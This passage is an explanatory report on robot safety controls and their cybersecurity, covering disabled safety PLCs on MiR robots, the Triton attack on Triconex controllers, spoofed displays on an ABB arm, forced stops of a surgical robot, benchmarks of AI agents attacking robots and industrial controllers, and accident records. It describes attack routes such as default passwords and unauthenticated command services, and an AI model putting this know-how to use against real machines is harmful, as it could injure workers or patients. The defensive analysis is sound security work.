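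The MiR250 also has emergency-stop buttons. Pressing one triggers a category 0 stop and closes spring-applied brakes. The robot then stays where it is until someone releases every emergency-stop button and presses a restart button. A manual-stop button on the control panel stops the motors in the same way, but MiR rates it only at performance level b, compared with d for the emergency stop, and its probability of dangerous failure per hour is about 77 times as high. People can also pause the robot through its ordinary software. According to the MiR250 manual, the safety PLC monitors the protective, emergency and manual stops, but not this software pause.

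### Replacing the safety program

*Case study* (Taurer, Breiling and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at Joanneum Research, an Austrian institute, remotely disabled the safety subsystem of a MiR100. Zhu and colleagues' book, co-written by one of those researchers, Bernhard Dieber, gives a fuller account.

The attack relied on default passwords and a network with no internal barriers, not on a programming error like the buffer overflow in Universal Robots' software. The robot runs its own wireless network, which still had a default password, and anyone who joined it could reach every connected device inside the robot, including the safety PLC. The PLC requires a password before it accepts a new program, but nobody had changed the default when the PLC was built into the robot. The researchers could therefore replace the safety program with a version that ignored the scanners, a change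 Zhu and colleagues call simple.

An attacker had to be within range of the robot's wireless network or already on its internal network. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, a US government advisory from 2021, scores the flaw at 8.8 out of 10 on that basis. MiR lists 9.8, the score the flaw would get if an attacker could exploit it from any distance.

Keeping such a robot off the internet would not have prevented the attack, because someone in the next corridor could have joined the robot's own wireless network. UVD Robots builds machines on the MiR100 that disinfect hospital rooms with ultraviolet light. *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, by the security company Alias Robotics, quotes a sales executive for these machines who argued that they operate independently of the internet and added, "I don't see how it can be externally hacked."

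After the change, the robot would have seemed to drive normally. According to a MiR250 manual on manuals.online, the safety scanners also send data to the navigation software, which steers the robot around obstacles. The altered program on the MiR100 changed only how the safety PLC handled the scanners' signals, so the robot could still detect a pallet in its path and drive around it.

The missing stop would matter when somebody stepped out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would reach them in two-thirds of a second. The navigation software might still brake or swerve, but it is not built or certified to do so reliably, and the function that should have cut the motor power would be gone. *CVE-2020-10276*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the change as hard to detect before something happens.

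In *Penetration Testing MiR*, Alias Robotics, which sells protective software for robots, reports disabling the safety functions of a physical robot weighing more than 70 kilograms and driving it into an object at 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a 70-kilogram robot carries about 79 joules of kinetic energy, or about 191 joules with a full load of 100 kilograms. The robot could also pin someone against a wall.

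Other flaws in the same robots let an attacker steer them. MiR states that taking control through the robot's web interface does not affect the emergency stop, because the safety PLC provides it. A hijacked robot running its original safety program should also still stop when its scanners detect a person. An attacker who also replaced that program could steer the robot at someone without triggering the scanner stop.

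### Whether the emergency stop could fail too

Zhu and colleagues add that the same kind of change could make the emergency stop useless. They devote one sentence to this and describe no test in which someone pressed the button on an altered robot. The official description of the flaw refers to disabling "the emergency stop in case an object is too close", which is the protective stop, so it does not confirm their claim.

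The manufacturer provides better evidence. MiR's advisory on the flaw, *PSA-007* (2021), states that an intruder could manipulate the safety PLC, "effectively disabling the emergency stop function", and does not limit this to stops triggered by objects that come too close. In its statement about the web interface, MiR also treats the emergency stop as a function the PLC provides, and the MiR250 manual lists it among the functions the PLC monitors.

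These statements make the claim very likely. If the button's signal reaches the motors only through the PLC's program, an attacker who replaces that program can disable the button in the same way as the scanners. A manufacturer also has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. The claim would be wrong if a separate circuit connected the button to the motor power, bypassing the PLC, but none of these accounts describes one.

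On a MiR100 with such a program, the button would still be there and would latch when someone pressed it. An inspector could discover the problem only by pressing the button while the robot was moving or by checking the program.

### Passwords, updates and newer models

Alias Robotics says that MiR disregarded reports of critical flaws in 2019, but Taurer and colleagues wrote in November of that year that MiR had acknowledged this flaw and was addressing it. About seven months later, in June 2020, MiR began shipping robots with a unique password for the safety PLC, printed on a sheet that comes with the robot.

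Also in June 2020, on the 24th, Alias Robotics made the flaw public. It had reported five groups of flaws to MiR on 4 May and then rejected a ten-year confidentiality agreement MiR wanted. It published well before the end of the 90 days it normally allows. Alias Robotics believes its pressure forced MiR to act, which may be partly true, although MiR already knew about the safety PLC. The same article promoted Alias Robotics' protective software for these robots, so the company had a commercial interest in portraying MiR as careless.

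MiR published an advisory in May 2021, eleven months after the disclosure. It covered all MiR robots shipped before June 2020, while the original record of the flaw, MITRE's *RVD#2558*, credits Dieber and lists only the MiR100.

Owners of those robots have to change the password themselves. The advisory lists every software version as affected, so a software update does not remove the flaw. CISA's separate advisory could mislead owners about this, because it covers ten flaws together, lists software before version 2.10.2.1 as affected and recommends upgrading. It also repeats MiR's instruction to change default passwords, but an owner who only installed the update would still have the old password on the safety PLC.

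Zhu and colleagues write that MiR has fixed the flaw. This is true of new robots, but older ones are fixed only if their owners act, and neither advisory includes an estimate of how many have. In 2021, Idaho State University's *Vulnerabilities Leave Automated Mobile Robots Susceptible to Attack* put MiR's total production at more than 5,000 robots, located in over 60 countries. Most of those had probably shipped before June 2020.

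Even a severity score designed for robots can mislead an owner deciding what to fix first. On the scale Alias Robotics uses, the default password on the robot's control dashboard scores 9.8 and the flaw in the safety PLC scores 9.4, although the safety PLC still works when an intruder has access only to the dashboard.

MiR publishes checksums of the approved safety configuration for its larger MiR600 and MiR1350, one for the safety PLC and others for the scanners. According to MiR's *Safety configuration file*, any modification changes the checksum. An owner can compare the robot's checksums with the published ones, which is more reliable than comparing them with a note on a cabinet that somebody may have replaced. As with the checksum on Universal Robots' arms, this helps only if somebody makes the comparison, and an intruder might be able to forge the checksum.

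Flaws still turn up in the robots' ordinary software. MiR's *MSA-16* describes a command injection flaw, found by a security team at Lockheed Martin, in all versions before 3.0.0. Someone with a user account on the robot could use the flaw to run commands on the main operating system. The advisory does not report any effect on the safety PLC. But if the main computer can still reach the PLC over the internal network, as on the MiR100, the unique password may be all that protects the safety program from an intruder who uses this flaw. MiR now says it runs a product security programme based on IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems.

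### Triton: what the intruders reached

The Triton intruders attacked an operating plant. Officials have not named it, but Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant's safety instrumented system, a set of Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, was meant to shut the process down in an emergency, for example if a pressure or temperature passed its limit.

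According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the plant's office and industrial networks until they reached the safety system. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* cites FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, as saying that the intruders then gained remote access to an engineering workstation, used to program the safety controllers, and installed the malware from it. The malware altered the controllers' built-in software while that software was running in memory. The FBI assessed that the malware's design gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system.

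The attackers could then have stopped the controllers from shutting the plant down when it became dangerous. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware to make the safety system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally. No court has tested these allegations, but the US government has publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

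The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, goes further, stating that the attackers programmed a sequence to destroy the plant. The technical evidence does not establish that. The industrial security company Dragos analysed Triton under another name in *TRISIS Malware* (2017), but did not receive the files meant to contain the replacement safety logic. It concluded that the consequences for safety were unknown. The intruders had clearly gained the ability to remove a protection, but how they planned to use it is less certain.

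### Why the plant shut down

Each Triconex controller contains three processor modules that run the same program. According to Dragos, every module votes on the outputs in each cycle. If one module's vote differs from the other two, the controller treats that module as faulty and takes it out of service. This protects the plant from random errors, such as a single flipped bit in memory.

FireEye found that the controllers shut the process down when a check comparing the program code in their redundant processors failed. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. According to SecurityWeek, Schneider Electric said its product had worked as designed, since it detected a potentially dangerous situation and shut the plant down.

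Both explanations are right, but the second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the safe design only determined what happened after the intruders made a mistake. If all three modules had run the same altered code without a fault, their results would have matched and the vote would not have detected the change.

The Department of Justice reports two automatic emergency shutdowns, and the FBI says the malware was used in June and August 2017. If each use caused one shutdown, as the dates suggest, the first shutdown did not end the attack. Investigators eventually found the malware while looking into a shutdown. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a joint advisory by CISA and two other US agencies, says the refinery was down for several days.

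After August, the intruders broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 they tried and failed to enter the computers of a US company that owned similar refineries. In *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report another intrusion by the same attacker at a different critical infrastructure facility, but their overview doesn't say that it involved safety controllers.

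### The key switch

A Triconex controller has a key switch on its front panel that blocks program changes in the run position and allows them in the program position. Dragos found that the switch had been in the program position while the plant was operating.

In December 2017, Dragos wrote that the malware did not exploit any inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. Schneider Electric later acknowledged a vulnerability, but maintained that the malware could compromise a controller only in program mode. The company had an obvious interest in pointing to its customer's mistake. Dragos, which had no such interest, also regarded the key's run position as a real barrier, although in one place it wrote only that the setting would make manipulation substantially less likely. Turning the key to run and removing it would very probably have stopped this attack.

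Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reproduces Schneider Electric's advice to use the program position only while configuring the controller, and otherwise to remove the key and store it securely. The article also notes that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice. Because the switch was in the program position and the network was connected, the intruders could reprogram the controller remotely, which should have required someone to be physically present.

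The FBI later recommended that plants keep records of key switch positions, check them regularly and show operators an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. Such an alarm would have helped here, because a switch in the wrong position does not disturb production and is easy to overlook.

In June 2018, Schneider Electric released new controller software that addressed the vulnerability. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack. Owners of older MiR robots are in much the same position, because a manufacturer's fix protects only the machines it is applied to.

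### The robot and the plant compared

| | MiR100 demonstration, 2019 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The robot's own wireless network, with a default password | Office network, plant network, then an engineering workstation |
| Skill | A simple change to the safety program | Custom malware for one controller model and firmware version |
| Detection | No obvious sign while driving | The controllers' own checks, after errors in the malware |
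| Physical lock on reprogramming | None mentioned in the published accounts | Key switch, left in the program position |

The difference in skill matters most for judging the risk to robots. Dragos thought that causing physical damage at a plant would require detailed knowledge of its process, including where no other protection would prevent it. Every safety instrumented system is different, so an attack on one plant does not transfer easily to the next. Transport robots, by contrast, are mass-produced, and their hazard is obvious to anyone who has seen one drive. Before June 2020, every MiR robot whose owner had not changed the password also had the same weakness.

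An attacker has much less to gain from a robot than from a refinery. A refinery is a strategic target, and the US government holds a state research institute responsible for Triton. A transport robot might injure one or two people. But the attack on the MiR100 took so little skill that it would not have needed state backing. A disgruntled former employee with some knowledge of automation might have managed it. Triton is therefore good evidence that someone will attack safety controllers, but weaker evidence about who would attack a robot or how often.

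A lock like the one on the Triconex would suit a robot well, because it would stop an intruder from changing the safety program over the network. The company would also lose the convenience of network updates, but engineers rarely need to change a safety program. If a company had 50 robots and a technician needed ten minutes at each, updating the whole fleet would take a little over eight hours.

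The switch must be locked before an attack, because locking it afterwards does not restore the original program. Software cannot bypass a switch that physically disconnects the circuit that writes the program, but if the controller's software only reads the switch's position, a flaw in that software might let an intruder bypass the lock. Buyers also need to check what a given key does. The MiR250 has one on its control panel, but MiR describes it as a selector for the operating mode and does not mention reprogramming.

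Another option would be a firewall inside the robot's network. For plants, Dragos describes firewalls that let other computers read data from the safety controllers but block attempts to reprogram them. A similar firewall between a robot's wireless network and its safety PLC would have blocked the route used on the MiR100, even with the default password in place. But someone has to configure a firewall and keep its software up to date, which a key switch doesn't require.

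### Attacks on robots in service

Published accounts of the MiR flaw describe demonstrations, and none reports an attack on a robot in service. In 2021, CISA noted that exploits for the group of flaws in its advisory were publicly available, so an attacker might not have had to develop one.

The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The refinery intrusion was discovered because faulty malware shut the plant down. A robot with a competently altered safety program might run for months until someone stepped in front of it, and the collision would look like the result of a failed scanner or a person moving too quickly. To detect the tampering, an investigator would have to read out the robot's safety program and compare it with the approved version.

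## Laboratory attacks that mislead the operator or trigger the stop

An intruder can endanger people even when the safety controller is unchanged and the emergency stop works. If the robot's screen shows a false state, somebody may walk up to a machine that is about to move. If the intruder triggers the stop, the machine may freeze when it needs to keep working. Researchers demonstrated a false display on an ABB industrial arm in 2017 and a forced stop on a surgical robot in 2015.

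### The ABB arm

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes experiments by the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro on an ABB IRB140, a conventional industrial arm, not a cobot. The arm has six joints, carries up to 6 kilograms and has to work in a cage. The set-up cost about $75,000, including the cage and installation.

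The controller cabinet holds a main computer that plans the movements, a second computer that drives the motors, and a safety board made mostly of relays and simple circuits. Users can't reprogram the safety board. The emergency-stop button and the enabling switch on the teach pendant are wired to this board, so the button is close to a hard-wired stop. The pendant's touchscreen gets its information from the main computer over a network cable, so everything it shows depends on software.

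The researchers found buffer overflows, fixed login details and a service that let outsiders run commands, and used them to take over the main computer without a valid password. They could then replace the pendant's software, because the pendant loaded it from the main computer at start-up without checking for a digital signature. An attacker would first have to reach the controller over a network. In databases of internet scans, the researchers found 28 robots from several manufacturers visible from the internet.

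They sorted the possible attacks into five classes, but did not take all of them equally far:

| What the intruder changes | Possible effect | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-control settings | Inaccurate or unstable movement | Ran the attack and measured the error |
| Calibration data | Erratic movement, damage to the arm | Prepared the files but did not start the arm |
| The robot's work program | Faulty products | Gained the access needed |
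| The state shown to the operator | Operator approaches a live robot | Ran the attack on the pendant |
| The real state of the robot | Robot changes mode unnoticed | Found evidence in a cobot's software |

For the first attack, the researchers halved the setting that determines how strongly the first joint corrects an error, and had the arm move in a straight line. The tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. An error of that size can ruin a workpiece, but an operator beside the arm would not have noticed it, according to Maggi, Quarta and colleagues in *Rogue Robots*, Trend Micro's own account of the work. The altered calibration data could have wrecked the arm, so instead of testing it, the researchers showed the files to a technician who normally operated the arm and who confirmed that they would be destructive. That is reasonable evidence where a test would cost tens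 of thousands of dollars, but the technician's prediction was not tested.

### Motors off on the screen, motors on in the arm

To mislead the operator, the researchers altered the pendant's software so that the screen showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode. The motors were actually on and the robot was in automatic mode, in which it runs a stored program without anyone holding the enabling switch. An intruder could then have started a program while the operator believed the arm could not move.

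The emergency-stop button would probably still have worked. Quarta and colleagues point out that an operator who notices something odd can promptly halt the robot with an electromechanical button, but one misled by the display will react too slowly to a quick, unexpected movement. Suppose a technician leans in to free a jammed part, with the tool half a metre away. At 1 metre per second, the tool arrives in half a second, probably before even someone watching for trouble could press the button. This technician has no reason to watch for trouble and may have put the pendant down to use both hands.

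This controller also has a key switch for choosing between manual and automatic mode, wired to the safety board, so a technician who looked at the key rather than the screen would have seen the true setting. Some versions of the controller, including the one in ABB's YuMi cobot, replace the key with a software setting. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but they studied its pendant software and found evidence that an intruder could change the mode without the operator's involvement. Maggi and colleagues write that they "easily" carried out attacks on both the displayed state and the real state, but the academic paper describes a test of only the false display, so the evidence for a secret change of mode is weaker.

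ABB replied in May 2017 that the mode shown on the pendant "is for information only" and not part of the safety system. It said that anyone entering the guarded area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop whatever the screen shows, because regulations require guards around that area. Maggi and colleagues answered that not every factory follows the rules and that their own set-up had not complied with them. In their survey of robot users, 60 percent had customised the safety measures. But only 20 of the 50 experts they contacted replied, and customising a measure does not necessarily weaken it.

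ABB has the better argument when the arm is caged, because a working gate switch protects the technician from a false display, provided nobody has bypassed it. That argument doesn't apply to cobots, which have no gate. Cobots have to rely on speed and force limits to protect the person, and an intruder could change those limits too on Universal Robots' older arms.

Quarta and colleagues suggest wiring a switch directly to the controller and requiring the operator to use it to confirm any critical change of state. Maggi and colleagues add that the enabling switch could serve this purpose. A lamp powered by the motor circuit would also help, because it would stay lit as long as the motors had power, whatever the software displayed.

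### ABB's fixes and wireless pendants

ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated them, and published a security advisory before the research came out. Its new software releases closed the buffer overflows, the fixed login and the route for running commands. But Quarta and colleagues list no corrected release for the unsigned pendant software, and write that some flaws are hard to remove without breaking the way the controller starts up. ABB considered the weak protection of stored passwords intentional, because it intended user accounts to prevent mistakes rather than attacks. Even so, ABB's response was much better than the one Universal Robots gave the same year. Quarta and colleagues note that factories may still put off updates for fear of downtime.

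A later study by most of the same researchers found a related weakness in robots from many manufacturers. CISA's *Robot Motion Servers* describes programs on robot controllers that accept target positions over a network without properly checking who sent them. An attacker with network access and extensive knowledge of industrial robots might partly control the arm's movements. Trend Micro recommends isolating such robots from other networks, possibly with a dedicated cable, so that only someone on site could send false data.

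Quarta and colleagues also warn about emergency stops that manufacturers implement in software and about wireless teach pendants, citing one from the Italian manufacturer Comau. An attacker who could interfere with the wireless connection might stop the robot during normal work or block a real emergency stop. They did not test any wireless pendants or describe how Comau protects its radio link, so their warning is about a type of design and gives little evidence on whether Comau's pendant is unsafe.

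### Forcing a surgical robot to stop

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker interferes with a robot's commands. At the University of Washington, they attacked the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon controls over a network from a console. Developers hope to use such systems in disaster areas and on battlefields, where the connection may run over a drone or a satellite.

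The Raven II's software halts the whole robot when a command would move an arm too fast or outside its permitted area. Bonaci and colleagues call this a "software E-stop", but it is strictly a protective stop because nobody presses a button.

The robot was vulnerable because it accepted correctly formatted commands from any sender. The researchers sent forged commands from another computer on the same network, and these took precedence over the surgeon's. A single command for an excessive movement halted the robot. By repeating it, they could keep anyone from properly resetting the robot, which would have made an operation impossible. The attack relied on the safety check correctly refusing each dangerous movement.

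In the wider study, twenty engineering students used the robot's arms to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, with no patient involved. In one experiment, the researchers delayed the messages between console and robot. The three participants whose times they list needed 33 to 65 seconds without a delay and 72 to 745 seconds with delays of up to 0.7 seconds. The students were not surgeons, but their times show how much longer a precise task can take even when the robot keeps running.

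A factory arm is usually safe when it stands still, but a surgical robot that stops mid-operation may leave instruments inside the patient and a bleeding vessel open. Bonaci and colleagues warn that any extra time in surgery can have severe consequences for the outcome and the patient's recovery. A hospital team might be able to take over by hand, but remote surgery is meant partly for places without a surgeon. The researchers concluded that an emergency stop can protect people in normal use but make them less safe during an attack.

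In a factory, a false stop mainly costs money. Quarta and colleagues quote a vice president of the robot manufacturer FANUC, who put the lost profit from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 per minute. At that rate, ten five-minute false stops would cost $1 million. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, suggests that a company could attack a software stop to interrupt a rival's production. Shah also points out that an attacker could stop an autonomous vehicle without access to its network by jamming its optical sensors. Frequent false stops could also endanger people by tempting workers to bypass the device that stops the line.

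### An AI agent halts a cobot

Alias Robotics, the security company that published the MiR flaws, reports that its AI agent halted a Universal Robots UR3e cobot with a command that required no password. The agent, a language model equipped with security tools, found the cobot by searching a local network. The exercise took 16 minutes and cost about 2 euros. The company's account is undated, promotes the software that ran the agent, and includes no success rate over repeated attempts.

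The agent used the Dashboard Server, the service in which Claroty's researchers later found the flaw that Universal Robots patched in 2026. It rediscovered that the service required no password, which had been public knowledge since 2020. It started with access to the robot's network, which an outside attacker would first have to gain. The command interrupted the robot's work through its ordinary software, and Alias Robotics reports no effect on the safety controller or the emergency-stop button.

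According to Alias Robotics, the same service can also start the robot and switch it off. An unexpected start would usually be more dangerous to someone nearby than an unexpected stop.

### How much skill AI agents replace

Alias Robotics' own measurements were less impressive. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that AI models scored about 70 percent on questions about security knowledge but had a success rate of 22 percent on 27 security challenges involving robots.

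Five months later, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported 38 vulnerabilities in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI agent guided by human operators completed the assessments in about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, and the paper states that the times are not controlled measurements. The paper's summary says that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but the 33-hour estimate implies that the agent was about five times as fast.

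Many of the flaws were simple. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting. The authors warn that somebody in radio range might be able to turn off the window cleaner's suction while it clung to the glass. Its makers could have found such a flaw without AI, but an AI agent lets a stranger check many products for the same mistake with little effort.

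In *PLCBench*, university researchers Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulated processes, such as heating and filling tanks. They gave AI agents a controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds. The agents had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change.

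The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the next-best model in 15 of 48. In 98 runs, the agent never read data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state. One task required holding a temperature above 130°C without passing 135°C, where an automatic protection would start cooling. These were ordinary controllers, not safety PLCs, and the agents were not allowed to reprogram them. On a robot, however, a single movement can injure someone, so an attack might cause harm even if it could not sustain its effect for 30 seconds.

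*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a longer test, in which an agent must complete seven steps to attack a simulated industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all seven, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that its simulated networks lack active defenders, so a well-monitored factory would be harder to attack, but many robots are in workshops where nobody monitors the network.

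It is less clear how much AI helps people with little skill. AISI commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND, in which 157 people attempted attacks on computer systems, half of them with AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models also refused requests from half of the participants using AI.

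That trial used models from 2025 and measured people working with AI, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured agents working largely on their own. A novice who can hand the whole task to a capable agent needs less skill than one who asks it for advice. Refusals may not hold novices back for long either, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download. AISI found that downloadable models had reached the level of closed models from four to seven months earlier, in tests covered by The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

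The evidence is strong that AI agents make it faster and cheaper to find simple flaws such as a missing password, but weaker on whether a complete beginner could carry out a whole attack on a robot. None of these studies tested whether an agent could disable a cobot's emergency stop. Even so, manufacturers should no longer rely on few people understanding robots to keep an open command service safe.

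### Easy to send in an emergency, hard to forge

A remote stop has to be immediately available to anyone entitled to use it, including someone who is frightened, wearing gloves or holding the pendant for the first time, but not to a stranger. The UR3e's remote stop was so readily available that a stranger could use it too.

Authentication lets the robot reject messages forged by an outsider. The pendant and the robot share a secret key, which the pendant uses to add a code to each message. Nobody without the key can calculate the code, and the robot ignores messages whose code is wrong. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp, covered by the code, so that the robot can reject a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

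When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the Raven II's traffic on an ordinary computer, processor load did not rise noticeably and memory use rose by about 3 megabytes. The figures for a built-in version might differ because this was a separate computer between the console and the robot. Bonaci and colleagues recommend at least authenticating every message sent over public networks.

Managing the keys takes more work. Somebody has to pair each pendant with the right robot, replace lost pendants and cancel their keys. A mistake could leave a worker holding a red button that stops a different machine, or none. Some proposals for a remote kill switch would require many people to be able to send the stop, which would give a thief more chances to steal a key. A password prompt before each stop would be worse, because it would delay the person in the emergency. The pairing therefore has to happen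 in advance, so that one press stops the robot.

Even if stop commands are authenticated, an attacker could still block them by jamming the radio or flooding the network. The remedy is a heartbeat signal, which works like the regular messages of PROFIsafe. The pendant keeps sending messages that the button has not been pressed, and the robot stops when the messages cease. Jamming, a flat battery or a broken transmitter then stops the robot instead of disabling the button without warning.

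The designer has to decide how many missing messages the robot tolerates before it stops. Suppose the pendant sends 20 messages a second, one every 50 milliseconds, and interference destroys 1 percent of them at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages, it reacts within 100 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time. But two losses in a row would occur about seven times an hour, and no factory would accept that many false stops. If the robot waits for four missing messages, false stops fall to about one in 1,400 hours, but the arm travels 20 centimetres before it begins to brake. Real interference often comes in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent than calculated here.

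The Raven II tolerated up to a second of lost data, which helped it work over unreliable connections but also helped the forged commands get through. If a wireless emergency stop had the same tolerance, a factory arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel up to a metre further before stopping.

A heartbeat also needs authentication. Otherwise an attacker could block the real pendant's messages and send false ones to keep the robot running after someone had pressed the button. Even a genuine heartbeat shows only that the sender is running and has the key. The ABB arm's main computer regularly sends such a signal to the safety board, but an intruder who controlled that computer could presumably keep sending it. A receiver that the intruder can't reprogram, such as a separate safety controller with locked settings, therefore has to determine when the robot stops.

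With both measures in place, an attacker who lacks the key can no longer prevent a stop, but anyone with a jammer can still cause one. This is the right choice for most factory arms, because an unwanted halt is better than a button that doesn't work, but it could be wrong for a surgical robot. Bonaci and colleagues propose monitoring the connection for signs of interference, such as two competing streams of commands, and raising an alarm. This gives the surgical team time to react but can't restore a blocked connection, so someone near the patient has to be able to take over.

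Designers can also let a robot accept a stop from any paired device but require a manual reset at the machine before it restarts, as after an ordinary emergency stop. A forged stop would then delay work without creating the danger of a forged start. Someone would have to walk to the robot after every false alarm, which could take hours in a large warehouse if an attacker halted the whole fleet.

A wired button on the robot avoids most of this conflict because pressing it requires physical access but no password. A stranger elsewhere on the network can't press it, but the person in danger has to be able to reach it.

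## Accident records: when a stop button helps and when it does not

Robots were injuring workers long before anyone attacked one over a network, so ordinary accidents can help show whether people reach a stop button in time. Researchers who count robot injuries can rarely tell whether anyone pressed a stop button, which makes official investigations of single accidents more useful than statistics. In several investigations, the button was too far away or someone pressed it too late. In others, a robot that had already stopped started again.

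### Deaths and injuries in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 robot-related deaths, found by searching official descriptions of fatal work accidents for words such as "robot" and "cobot". In 32 of these deaths, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died while someone was maintaining the robot, most often freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

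Most of these robots appeared to be conventional industrial machines. Layne gives no separate figure for cobots, which were rare for much of the period, so the study is poor evidence about them.

The total also depends on what counts as a robot death. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works. Layne's count may be lower because it includes only cases with a confirmed robot, but Layne also believes the keyword search missed some deaths. Searches can also include deaths that robots didn't cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list of robot accidents investigated by the US workplace safety regulator, includes an entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

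Employers must report amputations, hospital admissions and the loss of an eye to OSHA. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. They recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and say measures that take effect after contact should focus on finger amputations. An emergency-stop button is badly suited to preventing these amputations, because a machine can sever a finger before anyone has time to react.

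*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of cases, with 1,076 claims. About 85 percent were for minor injuries that needed only medical care or kept the worker off work for a week or less. In many cases, a stop button could not have helped. Falls and overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, account for 336 claims. In 202 claims, some of which are probably also among those 336, the robot had no power.

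| Study | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Sanders and colleagues, severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Suresh and colleagues, compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

Suresh and colleagues classify 76 percent of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", but they based the label on the task, such as assembly, welding or handling material, and not on the model of robot. Claims were also more common in the early years, with 68 from manufacturing in 2001 and 23 in 2020, and Universal Robots did not start selling its arms until 2008. Many of the "collaborative" claims therefore very likely involved conventional robots. None of the three studies gives an injury rate for cobots.

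Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded whether anyone pressed a stop button. They could hardly have done so, because an Ohio claim describes the accident in one to three sentences, and more than half of the claims did not make clear whether the robot was in a cage. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accounts in the OSHA reports. Adding a question to the form about whether and how anyone tried to stop the machine would take very little effort.

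### Three accidents and the nearest button

In July 1984, a die-cast operator walked or climbed past a safety rail into the working area of a hydraulic robot, possibly to clear scrap metal off the floor. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the rear of the robot pinned him against a steel post, stalled against his chest and kept pressing. A colleague at the next machine, who could not see him, heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Other workers then struggled with the robot's teach pendant and gave up. They fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free him. He died five days later.

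NIOSH does not mention an emergency-stop button, so it is unclear where the nearest one was or whether the robot had one. Still, this is the kind of accident where a button could help most. X-rays showed no damage to bones or organs, and the worker died of brain damage after his heart had stopped, which suggests that the pressure on his chest took minutes to kill him. A button within his reach might have saved him if pressing it relieved the pressure instead of locking the robot in place. His colleagues could have used a button outside the rail more quickly than the pendant, but it was probably too late by the time they found him.

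The second accident happened at a water bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. The plant's driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when their sensors detected an obstacle. Strips of torn plastic wrap often hung from the forks and set off the alarm. The manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, according to Washington State FACE's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's programme for investigating deaths at work. After an emergency stop, the vehicle stayed still until someone reset it by hand. Without an emergency stop, it resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

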